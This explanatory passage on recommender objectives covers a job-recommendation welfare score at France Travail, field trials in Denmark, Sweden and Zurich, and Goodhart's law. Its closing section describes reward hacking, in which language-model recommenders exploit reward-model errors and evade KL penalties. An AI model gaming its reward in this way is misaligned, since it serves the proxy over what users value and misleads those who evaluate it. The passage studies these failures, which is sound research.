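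| Reward model with soft sorting | Many logged slates in varied orders | Errors on unfamiliar slates and from blending items | Low | The utility depends on the whole slate, and a live test can check the result |

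## A full example: job recommendations at the French public employment service

France Travail, the French public employment service, recommends vacancies to jobseekers. A team of economists and computer scientists set out to rank those vacancies by how much each would improve a jobseeker's welfare. They wrote this aim as a formula, deliberately leaving out employers' interests and wider social goals. They then trained several rankers and compared them in two randomised experiments.

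### The decision to apply

The formula comes from a model of job search in which an unemployed person comes across vacancies one at a time. Each vacancy has a utility U, which reflects its pay, location, hours and so on, and a probability p that an application leads to a job. The person also has a private reaction to it, ε, which the service can't observe. Applying costs effort k, and a rejection costs a further R. If V is the value of carrying on searching, the gain from applying is

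p × (U + ε − V) − (1 − p) × R − k

Rearranging gives

p × (U + ε − U*), where U* = V − R + (k + R) / p

The person applies if U + ε is above U*, which is higher for jobs with a lower chance of success. With V = 10, k = 0.05 and R = 0, U + ε has to be above 10.5 for a job with a 10% chance of success and above 15 for a job with a 1% chance.

An application therefore shows that a job was worth the effort of applying, but not by how much. This is a form of the inversion problem described earlier.

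### The welfare score

The value of showing someone a vacancy is the average gain it brings, counting zero when they don't apply:

Γ = p × E[ max(0, Δ + ε) ], where Δ = U − U*

The service can't observe Δ, but it can infer it from how often people apply. If Δ rises slightly while p stays the same, the quantity inside the average rises by the same amount for people who apply and stays at zero for everyone else. The slope of the average is therefore pₐ, the probability of applying. The researchers assume that ε follows a logistic distribution, so pₐ = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), and integrating this slope gives log(1 + e^Δ). Since 1 − pₐ = 1/(1 + e^Δ), this is the same as −log(1 − pₐ), and the score is

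Γ = p × [−log(1 − pₐ)]

up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Multiplying and dividing by pₐ splits the score into three parts:

Γ = p × pₐ × [−log(1 − pₐ) / pₐ]

These are the chance of being hired after applying, the chance of applying (pₐ), and the average surplus from a successful application among people who choose to apply. The average surplus is close to 1 when few people apply and grows without limit as pₐ approaches 1, because a job that almost everyone would apply for must be far better than the minimum they would accept.

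The model treats each vacancy's value as independent of the others, so by the earlier swap argument, the best list contains the vacancies with the highest Γ. Calculating Γ requires only two predictions, and the service has data on both applications and hires.

### Four vacancies

Suppose a jobseeker could see any of these vacancies:

| Vacancy | Chance of applying (pₐ) | Chance of a job after applying (p) | Joint chance (p × pₐ) | Surplus factor | Γ |
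| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.0180 | 2.56 | 0.0461 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.0200 | 1.12 | 0.0223 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 | 1.03 | 0.0154 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.0038 | 3.15 | 0.0120 |

Each way of ranking them produces a different order:

- by chance of applying: D, A, B, C
- by chance of a job after applying: C, B, A, D
- by joint chance: B, A, C, D
- by Γ: A, B, C, D

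D is a dream job that almost nobody gets, so a ranker trained on applications puts it first. C is easy to get but unappealing. Per 1,000 recommendations, B leads to 20 hires and A to 18, so an employment service that counts hires should prefer B. But by Γ, A is worth twice as much as B, because the jobs it leads to are much better for the people who get them.

The last two orders differ only because people apply often. If all four chances of applying were 100 times smaller, the surplus factors would all be between 1.00 and 1.01, and Γ would give the same order as the joint chance: B, A, C, D.

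### Two rankers that disagree

The researchers started with two rankers. The stated-preference ranker follows the same principles as the service's existing matching software. It checks how well a vacancy fits what the jobseeker asked for and adds up the results with fixed weights: 0.332 each for occupation and skills, 0.1 for location, 0.066 for pay, and less for criteria such as working hours and languages.

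The other ranker, Vadore.0, uses neural networks trained on past hires. For each person who found a job, training compares the vacancy they filled with others they did not:

L = Σ max(0, score of another vacancy − score of the filled vacancy + margin)

(The researchers' printed formula swaps the two scores.) This is a generic pairwise loss with hires as the labels. In tests on past data, the job a person got was among Vadore.0's top 100 vacancies about 57% of the time, compared with about 5% for the stated-preference ranker. The researchers converted Vadore.0's scores into probabilities by fitting a logistic curve to 79,097 applications, 3,469 of which led to a hire.

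To see how much the rankings differed, the researchers compared the top vacancy in each, out of 18,873, for 60,299 jobseekers in transport and logistics. On average, Vadore.0's top vacancy came 2,027th in the stated-preference ranking, and the stated-preference ranker's top vacancy came 4,403rd in Vadore.0's. The median positions were 381st and 3,093rd. Vadore.0's top vacancy typically had a 6% chance of success and a preference score of 0.46 out of 1, compared with 2% and 0.98 for the stated-preference ranker's.

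### The first experiment

In March 2022 the researchers emailed 102,314 jobseekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. Each participant saw ten vacancies chosen by one of five rankers, assigned at random, and rated the first two from 0 to 10. Two of the rankers were the original ones, and the other three were mixtures of them. Each mixture started with vacancies that ranked highly on either score, kept the top quarter, half or three-quarters by Vadore.0's score, and sorted those by stated preference.

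The table shows each ranker's results relative to the stated-preference ranker, with clicks and applications in percentage points.

| Ranker | Rating | Clicks | Applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vadore.0 | +0.15 | +0.46 | +0.07 |
| Mixture, top quarter | +0.21 | +0.43 | +0.05 |
| Mixture, top half | +0.24 | +0.64 | +0.07 |
| Mixture, top three-quarters | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.04 |

The top-half mixture had the highest ratings and raised clicks by about 15%. The researchers took this as support for combining both kinds of information. There is good evidence that the mixture beats the stated-preference ranker, but the mixture's lead over Vadore.0 is small enough to be due to chance. None of the differences in applications was significant at the 5% level, and only three people got a job through the recommendations.

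The experiments also let the researchers test their model of why people apply. Through random assignment, similar people received recommendations for vacancies with different preference scores and different chances of success, and both affected whether they applied. The researchers estimate that raising the chance of success from 2% to 6% has about the same effect as raising the preference score by 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranker that ignores the chance of success therefore leaves out something that matters a lot to applicants.

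### The second experiment

The researchers then built Vadore.2, a two-stage system described in *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers* (Bied et al., 2025). Vadore.0 selects 1,000 vacancies, and a more flexible neural network re-ranks them. This network also predicts hires, but its inputs include the separate parts of the stated-preference score and a prediction of whether the person will apply.

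The comparison also included three more rankers. One predicts only applications, and another mixes Vadore.2 with stated preferences, using the top-half rule. The third predicts hires with XGBoost's decision trees instead of neural networks, to help separate the effects of model type and objective. No ranker in the experiment was trained to maximise Γ itself.

In June 2023 Bied and colleagues invited 150,000 jobseekers in the same region, and 30,973 took part. Another 10,000 were due to get recommendations from the service's own software, but the comparison omits this group because the software's filters left about half of jobseekers with fewer than ten vacancies. The researchers registered the trial in September 2025, two years after it ended, so the registration can't show that they chose the outcomes before seeing the data.

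| Ranker | Rating | Clicks | Applications | Recommendations (approx.) | Hires (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated preference | 4.94 | 2.2% | 0.31% | 21,000 | 1 |
| Vadore.0 | 5.24 | 3.0% | 0.40% | 21,000 | 1 |
| XGBoost | 5.34 | 3.2% | 0.53% | 21,000 | 3 |
| Vadore.2 mixture | 5.52 | 3.4% | 0.53% | 83,000 | 13 |
| Vadore.2 | 5.58 | 3.4% | 0.60% | 83,000 | 4 |
| Applications | **5.74** | **3.5%** | **0.69%** | 83,000 | 10 |

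(The numbers of hires follow from the published rates. Three of the rankers have larger groups because the researchers tested each of them with four ways of presenting the recommendations.)

Vadore.2 and the application ranker led to about twice as many applications as the stated-preference ranker. The application ranker also received the highest ratings and the most clicks, so a team that judged the rankers by people's immediate responses would choose it. That choice would be a mistake if many of its extra applications went to vacancies like D.

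### Why hires could not settle the matter

There were too few hires to use as a check, though they are a natural one. The stated-preference ranker's hiring rate was 0.42 per 10,000 recommendations, after adjusting for the vacancies' positions in the list, and this rate rests on a single hire. The researchers' text gives the rate as 0.42 per thousand, but their tables use a unit of 10,000, and only that unit fits the other results.

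To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate r₁ to rate r₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

recommendations when both rates are very low. For a 20% rise from 0.42 per thousand, that is about a million. For a 20% rise from the correct rate of 0.42 per 10,000, it is about ten million, or a million people who each see ten vacancies. Only about one in five of the people invited took part, so the researchers would have to email five million jobseekers per group. Using the average rate for all six rankers, about one hire per 10,000 recommendations, would still require more than four million recommendations per group.

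Applications are common enough to compare between groups. Detecting a doubling of the application rate from 0.31% takes about 7,600 recommendations, and even the smallest groups had more than twice that many.

Even with enough data, the number of hires would be an incomplete measure of welfare. It counts every job equally, so it would favour vacancy B over vacancy A. The researchers also show that jobseekers who expect good recommendations to continue become choosier, because continuing to search has become more valuable. They accept fewer of the weaker vacancies, so some of their welfare gain comes from waiting for a better job.

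### The welfare comparison

The researchers therefore estimated Γ for the vacancies people saw. Using the scores from every ranker except XGBoost, they fitted one model to predict which recommendations led to an application and another to predict which applications led to a hire. They fitted the models on half the participants, calculated the results on the other half, and repeated this with 500 random splits. They also worked out which ten vacancies each person would have seen if the service had ranked everything available by Γ.

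| Ranker | p | pₐ | Γ (×10,000) | Share of the best possible Γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated preference | 0.43% | 0.25% | 0.32 | 24% |
| XGBoost | 1.14% | 0.49% | 0.83 | 61% |
| Vadore.0 | 1.38% | 0.44% | 0.85 | 63% |
| Vadore.2 mixture | 1.54% | 0.55% | 0.99 | 73% |
| Applications | 1.36% | 0.68% | 1.12 | 83% |
| Vadore.2 | 1.87% | 0.60% | 1.22 | 91% |
| Ranking by Γ | 1.94% | 0.66% | 1.35 | 100% |

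By this measure, Vadore.2 is the best ranker tested and comes within 10% of the optimum, and the application ranker also does well. The loss from using a simpler prediction is modest because people apply for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they see. The surplus factor is then almost exactly 1, so Γ is nearly the same as the joint chance of applying and being hired. A service whose users apply this rarely could rank by the joint chance and lose very little, but it would lose more if they applied often, as in the four-vacancy example.

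The results are weaker evidence for training on a task-specific utility. Vadore.0 and Vadore.2 both learn to predict hires. Vadore.2 does better because it has more informative inputs and a more flexible model, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The welfare model did help the researchers decide which inputs to add.

The ranking in the table also depends on very little data about hiring. The experiment produced 1,752 applications and about 32 hires, so the researchers estimated the effects of several scores from about 16 hires in each half. The published margins of error are narrow, but they leave out the uncertainty from fitting the models in each split. The comparison may also favour Vadore.2, because its score is the main predictor of hiring in the fitted model, while XGBoost's score isn't included.

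The fitted models imply about 10 hires for Vadore.2 and 8 for its mixture with stated preferences, but the actual numbers were about 4 and 13. If the two rankers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 20. With six rankers there are 15 pairs to compare, so this split may well be due to chance. Still, the hires give no reason to prefer Vadore.2 to the mixture.

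### What the welfare score assumes

Nobody asked the jobseekers whether they ended up better off, so Γ measures welfare only if the model of their decisions is right. That model assumes that people know their chances. If someone greatly overestimates their chance of getting vacancy D, they will apply even if it is only slightly better than their other options, and the formula will overestimate how good the job is for them.

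The ranking also depends on the distribution assumed for ε. With a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the same probabilities put D slightly above C, making the order A, B, D, C. The researchers say their experiments support the general account of behaviour but do not identify the exact distribution.

People may also fail to apply because they never opened the advert. Job seekers clicked on about 3.4% of Vadore.2's recommendations and applied to 0.60%, or about 18% of those they clicked on. If people decide whether to apply only after opening an advert, the relevant chance of applying is that 18%, and the surplus factor is about 1.10 instead of 1.003. The difference between Γ and the joint chance could then matter more than the researchers' estimates suggest, especially for vacancies where most people who open the advert apply.

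Everyone in both experiments got recommendations, so the results can't show whether any of the rankers is better than leaving people to search by themselves. The participants were also the minority who opened an email and agreed to take part. The score covers only jobseekers, so it doesn't count the benefit to an employer of getting a more suitable applicant or the burden of getting 200 unsuitable ones.

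### When many people get the same advice

The model also leaves out competition between jobseekers. It ranks vacancies separately for each person and treats p as fixed, but p falls when the service recommends the same vacancy to many people, as in the earlier example of Ann and Ben. Suppose 50 people apply for a vacancy with one opening, and each has a 10% chance of being suitable. The expected number of hires is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995. If 40 of them instead spread out evenly over four other vacancies, each with one opening and an 8% chance of being suitable, the expected number is 0.65 + 4 × 0.57 = 2.9. Almost three times as many people find work, even though those 40 each get a recommendation that looks worse for them.

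A Danish trial shows that this can happen in practice. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) studied everyone in Denmark who was receiving unemployment benefits, about 92,000 people. Some saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they had chosen, some saw suggestions for other occupations, and some saw both. The suggestions were based on data about the successful job moves of similar workers. The researchers also gave advice to a larger share of jobseekers in some regions than in others.

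In regions where fewer than half of jobseekers got advice, either kind raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year. Recipients did only about as well as the control group in regions where more than three-quarters of jobseekers got advice. Jobseekers without advice did no worse in those regions, and possibly slightly better. Altmann and colleagues found that recipients were applying to the same occupations and crowding each other out, while jobseekers without advice faced less competition from them. A pilot that gives advice to one jobseeker in ten could therefore show a large gain that disappears when the service extends the advice to everyone.

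*Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) cites evidence of similar crowding from information and recommendation tools in Chile's school choice system.

### Aiming for total employment

One solution is to choose everyone's recommendations together. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues did this at the same French service, with about 800,000 jobseekers and 40,000 workplaces (*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, 2024). They aimed to maximize total expected employment. Their model combined each firm's predicted hiring with the cost of changing occupation, and it assumed that each additional application to a firm is worth less than the one before. The solution gave a probability of recommending each firm to each jobseeker, and they drew the recommendations at random from those probabilities.

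About 500,000 people received recommendations by email, and the other 300,000 formed a control group. The emails raised the rate at which people found short-term jobs by 1%. Recommending a firm to someone increased their chance of working there by 18%, and applications to recommended firms were 2.7 times as likely to succeed as applications to the average firm on the service's platform.

The overall gain was small mainly because few people changed where they applied. According to Behaghel and colleagues, the emails raised the chance of applying to a recommended firm by about one percentage point, and about one in 143 of the extra applications succeeded. The trial also varied how many recommendations each firm received. Applications seemed less likely to succeed at firms that received more of them, but the estimates were imprecise. The trial shows that a service can account for crowding on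 a large scale, but it does not show how many jobs this adds.

### Training on clicks

In *How can AI improve search and matching?*, Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) used a much more generic target, training a recommender only on clicks. It recommends adverts viewed by other jobseekers who have looked at the same adverts as the user. The researchers tested it for a year on Sweden's largest job board, with 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies, and randomised both who saw recommendations and which vacancies could appear in them.

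People who received recommendations clicked 44% more on the recommended vacancies and slightly less on others. Their employment rate over the next six months was about 0.65% higher than the control group's, a statistically significant difference. A recommender with no model of welfare or hiring can therefore help people find work. Le Barbanchon and colleagues also found that the extra applications were less likely to lead to a job than the ones people would have sent anyway. This is a drawback of training on clicks, since the recommender has no information about who gets hired.

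Crowding had little effect in Sweden. One likely reason is that the recommendations were for specific vacancies and differed from person to person, whereas the Danish advice directed similar people to the same occupations. The recommendations also increased applications to recommended vacancies by only 9%, so they added little competition. Recommending less popular vacancies had larger effects on employment, which suggests a click-based recommender could increase employment more by avoiding jobs that already attract many applicants.

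The Swedish and French results can't show which target is better. The Swedish recommendations appeared whenever people visited the job board, while the French ones came by email, and the trials measured different kinds of employment. A fair test would randomly assign jobseekers in the same labour market to recommenders with different targets.

Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, ran a comparison like this in Zurich, with just over 1,250 jobseekers and a control group. One version of their platform recommended occupations similar to the person's last job. The other used the person's results on tests of 12 skills and traits, such as reading comprehension and tolerance of stress. Over eight months, both versions seemed to help people find work, but neither average effect was statistically significant.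 The skill-based version clearly helped people who had little experience in their last job and whose skills had been a poor match for it. This makes sense because those people lose the least by changing occupation, but the result comes from one subgroup of a small trial.

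## Why a loosely tied objective drifts from what people value

The Swedish job recommender learned only from clicks, yet it helped people find work. Clicks can be a useful proxy because, in past data, items that get more clicks also tend to be more valuable. Training a ranker to maximise clicks is risky because this relationship may not hold for the items with the very highest scores.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the law by writing

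score = value + error

and asking what happens to the value of items as one selects for higher scores. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur.

### Three kinds of proxy

Suppose the value of articles to a reader follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is independent of value and also normal, with mean 0 and variance 3. Value then accounts for a quarter of the variance in scores, so

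E[value | score] = score × 1/(1 + 3)

An article with a score of 4 has an expected value of 1, and the other 3 points are error. If a ranker picks the highest-scoring of 100 articles, its pick has an average score of about 5.0 and an average value of 1.25. With 10,000 articles, the averages rise to 7.7 and 1.9. Choosing from more articles still helps the reader, but a team that looks only at the score will think it has gained four times as much as it has.

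The gain can vanish if a few errors are huge, even when the score correlates strongly with value. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 articles in 1,000 and too high by 10 for the other, perhaps because bots clicked on it. The correlation between score and value is still 0.95.

| Show only articles scoring above | Share of articles | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 2.27 |
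| 3 | 0.23% | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.10% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 5, almost every article shown is one of the faulty ones, which are no better on average than articles picked at random. A threshold above 10 would help again in this example, because all the errors are the same size. A heavy-tailed error has no maximum size, and its extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential decay. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the selected items returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, expected value instead grows without limit.

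El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. Under their rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 can become counterproductive when a system selects less than the top 14% of items. With normal errors and the same correlation, their formula puts that threshold at about one item in 50 billion. A feed that shows 10 of 10,000 candidates selects the top 0.1%, so a high correlation alone does not show that its proxy is safe. Both results assume independent errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that the result for light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, still holds, while heavy-tailed errors can still cause over-optimisation.

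In the third case, the proxy rewards something harmful:

- score = quality + 2 × sensationalism
- value = quality − sensationalism

Suppose an article's score is its quality plus twice its sensationalism, while its value to readers is its quality minus its sensationalism. If quality has a variance of 1 in past articles and sensationalism, which is unrelated to it, has a variance of only 0.1, the correlation between score and value is 0.64. Picking high-scoring articles from that collection helps readers, because differences in score come mostly from quality. But an article with an average quality of 0 and a sensationalism of 5 scores 10 and has a value of −5, and making it more sensational would raise its score and lower its value further.

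*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists the four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished. The normal case is "regressional", where the proxy is merely imprecise. In "extremal" cases, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy correlated with what people value, as with the highly sensational article. The earlier example of replies is a "causal" case, because replies predicted that people would stay but did not cause them to. In "adversarial" cases, people exploit the proxy, as publishers do when they learn what the ranker rewards.

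### When the objective leaves something out

A proxy can also fail because it leaves something out, even if everything it includes is good and measured without error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, interaction quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four amounts. Because people's attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, interaction quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is hardest. The designers train the system to maximise only revenue and interaction quality.

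Suppose the feed starts out diverse and healthy but earns little. The starting figures below are invented.

| Stage | Revenue | Interaction quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | **20.0** |
| Proxy maximised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | **14.1** | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because revenue and interaction quality start out scarce. Past the midpoint, the loss of diversity and well-being from each further gain outweighs the benefit.

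Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Their stronger theorem gives conditions under which utility eventually falls below any given level. The theorem requires that people want more of every attribute and that each attribute uses up a shared resource. Pushing the system too far in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The optimiser must also keep running on an unchanged objective. In the example, the damage stops at 14.1 because reducing diversity below zero would not free any more attention.

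Real recommenders may not meet these conditions. For example, better conversations might improve community well-being, in which case an omitted attribute would rise along with the proxy. A platform could test the model by giving random groups of users feeds optimised to different degrees. If the model applies, the omitted qualities should decline steadily with more optimisation, and overall utility should rise and then fall.

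One remedy in the model is to hold the omitted attributes at their current levels, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Platforms' guardrails on diversity are a crude version of this. Another is to revise the objective regularly to include whichever attributes add the most utility per extra unit of the shared resource. At the start of the example, revenue adds 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25 per unit and diversity adds 1/(2 × 6.8) = 0.07, so revenue belongs in the objective. When all four amounts reach 5, the rates are equal and the operator should stop.

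### A user with two selves

In the cases so far, the designers can define value even if they can't measure it. The problem is harder when people's own behaviour reflects conflicting preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), an earlier paper by three of the smart pantry researchers, models this conflict. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

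Each user has a deliberate self and an impulsive self. The deliberate self gets an average value v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item it stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self moves straight on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the deliberate self has had enough. Once the deliberate self has finished, every further item costs W and brings nothing. This gives

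welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't if expected welfare is negative. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and suppose the platform gradually makes its content harder to put down:

| Impulsive pull (p) | Items per session | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
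| 0.8 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.83 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stops visiting) | 0 |

Sessions nearly double in length while welfare falls almost to nothing, and then the user quits without warning. If the platform had instead kept its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.89 with no impulsive pull, sessions would also have lasted nine items, but welfare would have been 9. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by session length alone.

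Content that is harder to put down can raise welfare in this model. If v rises by the same amount as p, because gripping videos are also more enjoyable, welfare rises from 5 to 6.5 at p = 0.55. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.90, where sessions are longest.

The model assumes that the deliberate self knows how a typical visit will turn out and that items are interchangeable. An experiment that adds a pause between autoplayed videos could test its main idea. If impulse keeps people in the app, the pause should shorten their sessions and make them value their visits more. If they watch because they want to, the pause should only annoy them. The model also predicts that some heavy users will leave abruptly, without first using the app less.

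### When engagement misses how much people gain

Engagement can be a poor objective even if people always choose what is best for them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, model a service that shows two items per visit, from which the user picks one or neither. Everyone gets moderate value from popular items, while a small fraction p of users love niche items and the rest dislike them. A niche item's average value is (1 − p)/p to fans and −1 to everyone else, which averages to zero across all users.

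If fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement shows everyone two popular items on every visit and never identifies the fans. Besbes and colleagues compare it with a policy that starts with one popular and one niche item. After each visit, this second policy updates the probability that the user is a fan based on the user's choice. If the probability falls below its starting level, the policy switches to showing only popular items.

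When popular items are worth 1 and fans are very rare, the exploring policy produces 53.4% more utility and 0.12% less engagement, provided the platform values each visit at 99% of the one before. If the platform values only the current visit, the policy still produces 29.3% more utility, but engagement falls by 10.6%.

The difference is large because engagement measures whether someone picks an item, not how much they gain from it. Suppose 1% of users are fans, so a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. With two popular items, a user picks something on 84% of visits. Adding a niche item raises this to nearly 100% for fans. That is only 0.16 more picks per fan per visit, but their utility rises by almost 100.

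The size of the gain therefore depends on assuming that each fan benefits more when fans are rarer. A planner who gives less weight to very large gains for a few people would see a smaller improvement. In numerical tests with other distributions of value, engagement and utility still conflicted when few people liked niche items. A service could test the prediction by showing niche items to a random sample of new users and later asking how much they would miss what they had found. If the prediction holds, a few should report very large gains, and total clicks should change little.

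### What it takes to steer a feed

Users can also try to train the recommender by skipping things they don't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead a user must plan for this to be worthwhile. In the main case, content is either tempting or rewarding. The user decides whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay, and they stay longer with tempting content. The algorithm maximises engagement and infers each user's type from what they open. Tempting content is the default because other users really do prefer it.

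Suppose a tempting item gives this user a reward of 9 and a rewarding one gives 10. Refusing a tempting item now costs 9, and in return each later recommendation is better by 1. The refusal pays only if the user's planning horizon, counted in interactions, is longer than

reward of the better kind / difference in reward = 10 / (10 − 9) = 10

A user with a shorter horizon does best by accepting the tempting content, so the algorithm keeps showing it. If the tempting item gave only 5, a horizon of just over 2 would be enough to make refusing it worthwhile. Users therefore need the longest horizons when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative, although they then lose less from each tempting item.

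A "not interested" button makes steering the algorithm easier because users can show dislike without giving up the whole reward. If using the button reduces the reward by 0.5 and people stay twice as long with tempting items, the horizon needed in the example falls from 10 to 6. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how users behave, and the model leaves out content creators. A platform could test the result by randomly varying how easy the button is to reach. More people should use the button when it is easier to reach, and the change should most help those who previously put up with tempting content because skipping it wasn't worth the trouble.

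### Creators and tastes that adapt

The models of the two selves and of steering treat the available content as fixed, but creators respond to what the ranker rewards. Take the earlier score of quality plus twice sensationalism, and suppose a publisher maximizes that score minus the effort of production, ½(quality² + sensationalism²). The publisher then chooses a quality of 1 and a sensationalism of 2, which gives readers a value of 1 − 2 = −1. If the score counted only quality, the publisher would choose 1 and 0, and readers would get a value of 1. Data from before the ranker would not show this problem, because publishers then had no reason to write for the score. BuzzFeed and political parties described this kind of response in their complaints about Facebook's weights.

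Ordinary users adapt too. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that people copy the style of posts that get a lot of engagement, which makes hostility between groups more common. This is part of a broader account of why accurate predictions can lead to bad outcomes for society. Lerman calls the problem "functional misalignment", because the system works as designed but its objective differs from people's goals. It has three causes:

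- Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so a model of behaviour mostly learns the former.
- What people do affects what the system shows them, which in turn affects what they do.
- Across millions of people, these loops produce effects such as polarisation that nobody intended.

On this account, more data and better predictions won't help and may make things worse. Lerman's clearest evidence for feedback loops is MusicLab, a 2006 experiment in which people rated songs by unknown artists. When a site ranked the songs by earlier downloads, a few became far more popular than the rest, and the successful songs varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, measured in a control group, predicted its popularity poorly.

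MusicLab had no personalisation and no model of engagement, so it supports the second cause but provides little evidence about the first. Lerman also acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health. An account that covers polarisation, eating disorders and unfair crowdsourcing is hard to refute as a whole, but its parts lead to separate predictions. For example, models should predict quick reactions more accurately than slow ones, and a ranker trained on engagement should show more content that provokes quick reactions than one trained on people's considered judgments. The next section covers an audit of Twitter that tests a related claim.

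A recommender may also change what people like. Suppose someone values long articles at 0.6 and short clips at 0.5. After three months of a feed full of clips, they value articles at 0.3 and clips at 0.7. The clips were the better choice only by their later tastes, but in the engagement log the change would appear only as an improvement in the feed's predictions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a simple recommender that influences its user's preferences and find that optimising the measure can then harm the real goal. They conclude that tests on a fixed dataset are insufficient, because such data doesn't change in response to the algorithm. To detect a change in tastes, a platform would have to ask the same people about their preferences repeatedly and compare their answers with those of people who had a different feed.

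### Over-optimised reward models

The ByteDance test suggested that a ranker can exploit errors in its reward model, which is another kind of proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation moves towards outputs that the reward model scores much too high. *OxygenREC-v2* (2026) describes the same problem in recommenders that generate items directly.

In two recent lines of work, engineers trained a language model to recommend products, using an older recommender's scores as the reward. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) found that this reward kept rising even as recommendations became less accurate. NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, was 0.041 for the top ten items with this reward and 0.122 with a reward based on whether the model named the product the person chose next.

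Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, found that recommendations can become less varied while accuracy barely changes. On Amazon beauty products, the share of people whose next product appeared in their top ten fell only from 8.51% to 8.43%, but the number of different products ranked first across 15,750 people fell from 1,317 to 837. On sports products, that number fell from 840 to 169. The older recommender put 3,407 different beauty products first when it ranked them itself, so it was not the source of this sameness.

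To find the cause, they split each score into two parts:

score(person, item) = item's average score over everyone + this person's difference from that average

Training on the first part alone left only 32 different beauty products in first place, probably because the language model can increase its reward by showing generally high-scoring products to everyone, which is easier than learning who likes what. Training on the second part alone raised the number to 1,830. Dividing the second part by how much each item's score varies between people raised the number to 1,915 for beauty products and 1,652 for sports products.

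These corrections made recommendations more varied but not clearly better. The next product was in the top ten for 8.18% and 4.64% of people, compared with 8.51% and 4.73% before any training on the reward. These results are for products represented by codes based on their descriptions; accuracy rose slightly when each product had a separate code. The tests also used past purchases, so they can't show whether people would have preferred the more varied recommendations.

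Engineers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the new policy for moving away from the old one. They usually measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to each output. Li and colleagues made the penalty ten times stronger, but the number of beauty products in first place rose only from 837 to 847.

Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the old policy produces a certain output once in 100,000 times, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000. A new policy that produces it once in 1,000 times gains 9.9 in average reward while diverging from the old policy by only 0.004, and users gain nothing. However, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed in the two language reward models the researchers examined. The failure that Li and colleagues found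 doesn't require heavy-tailed errors, because an item's average score is a systematic part of the reward.

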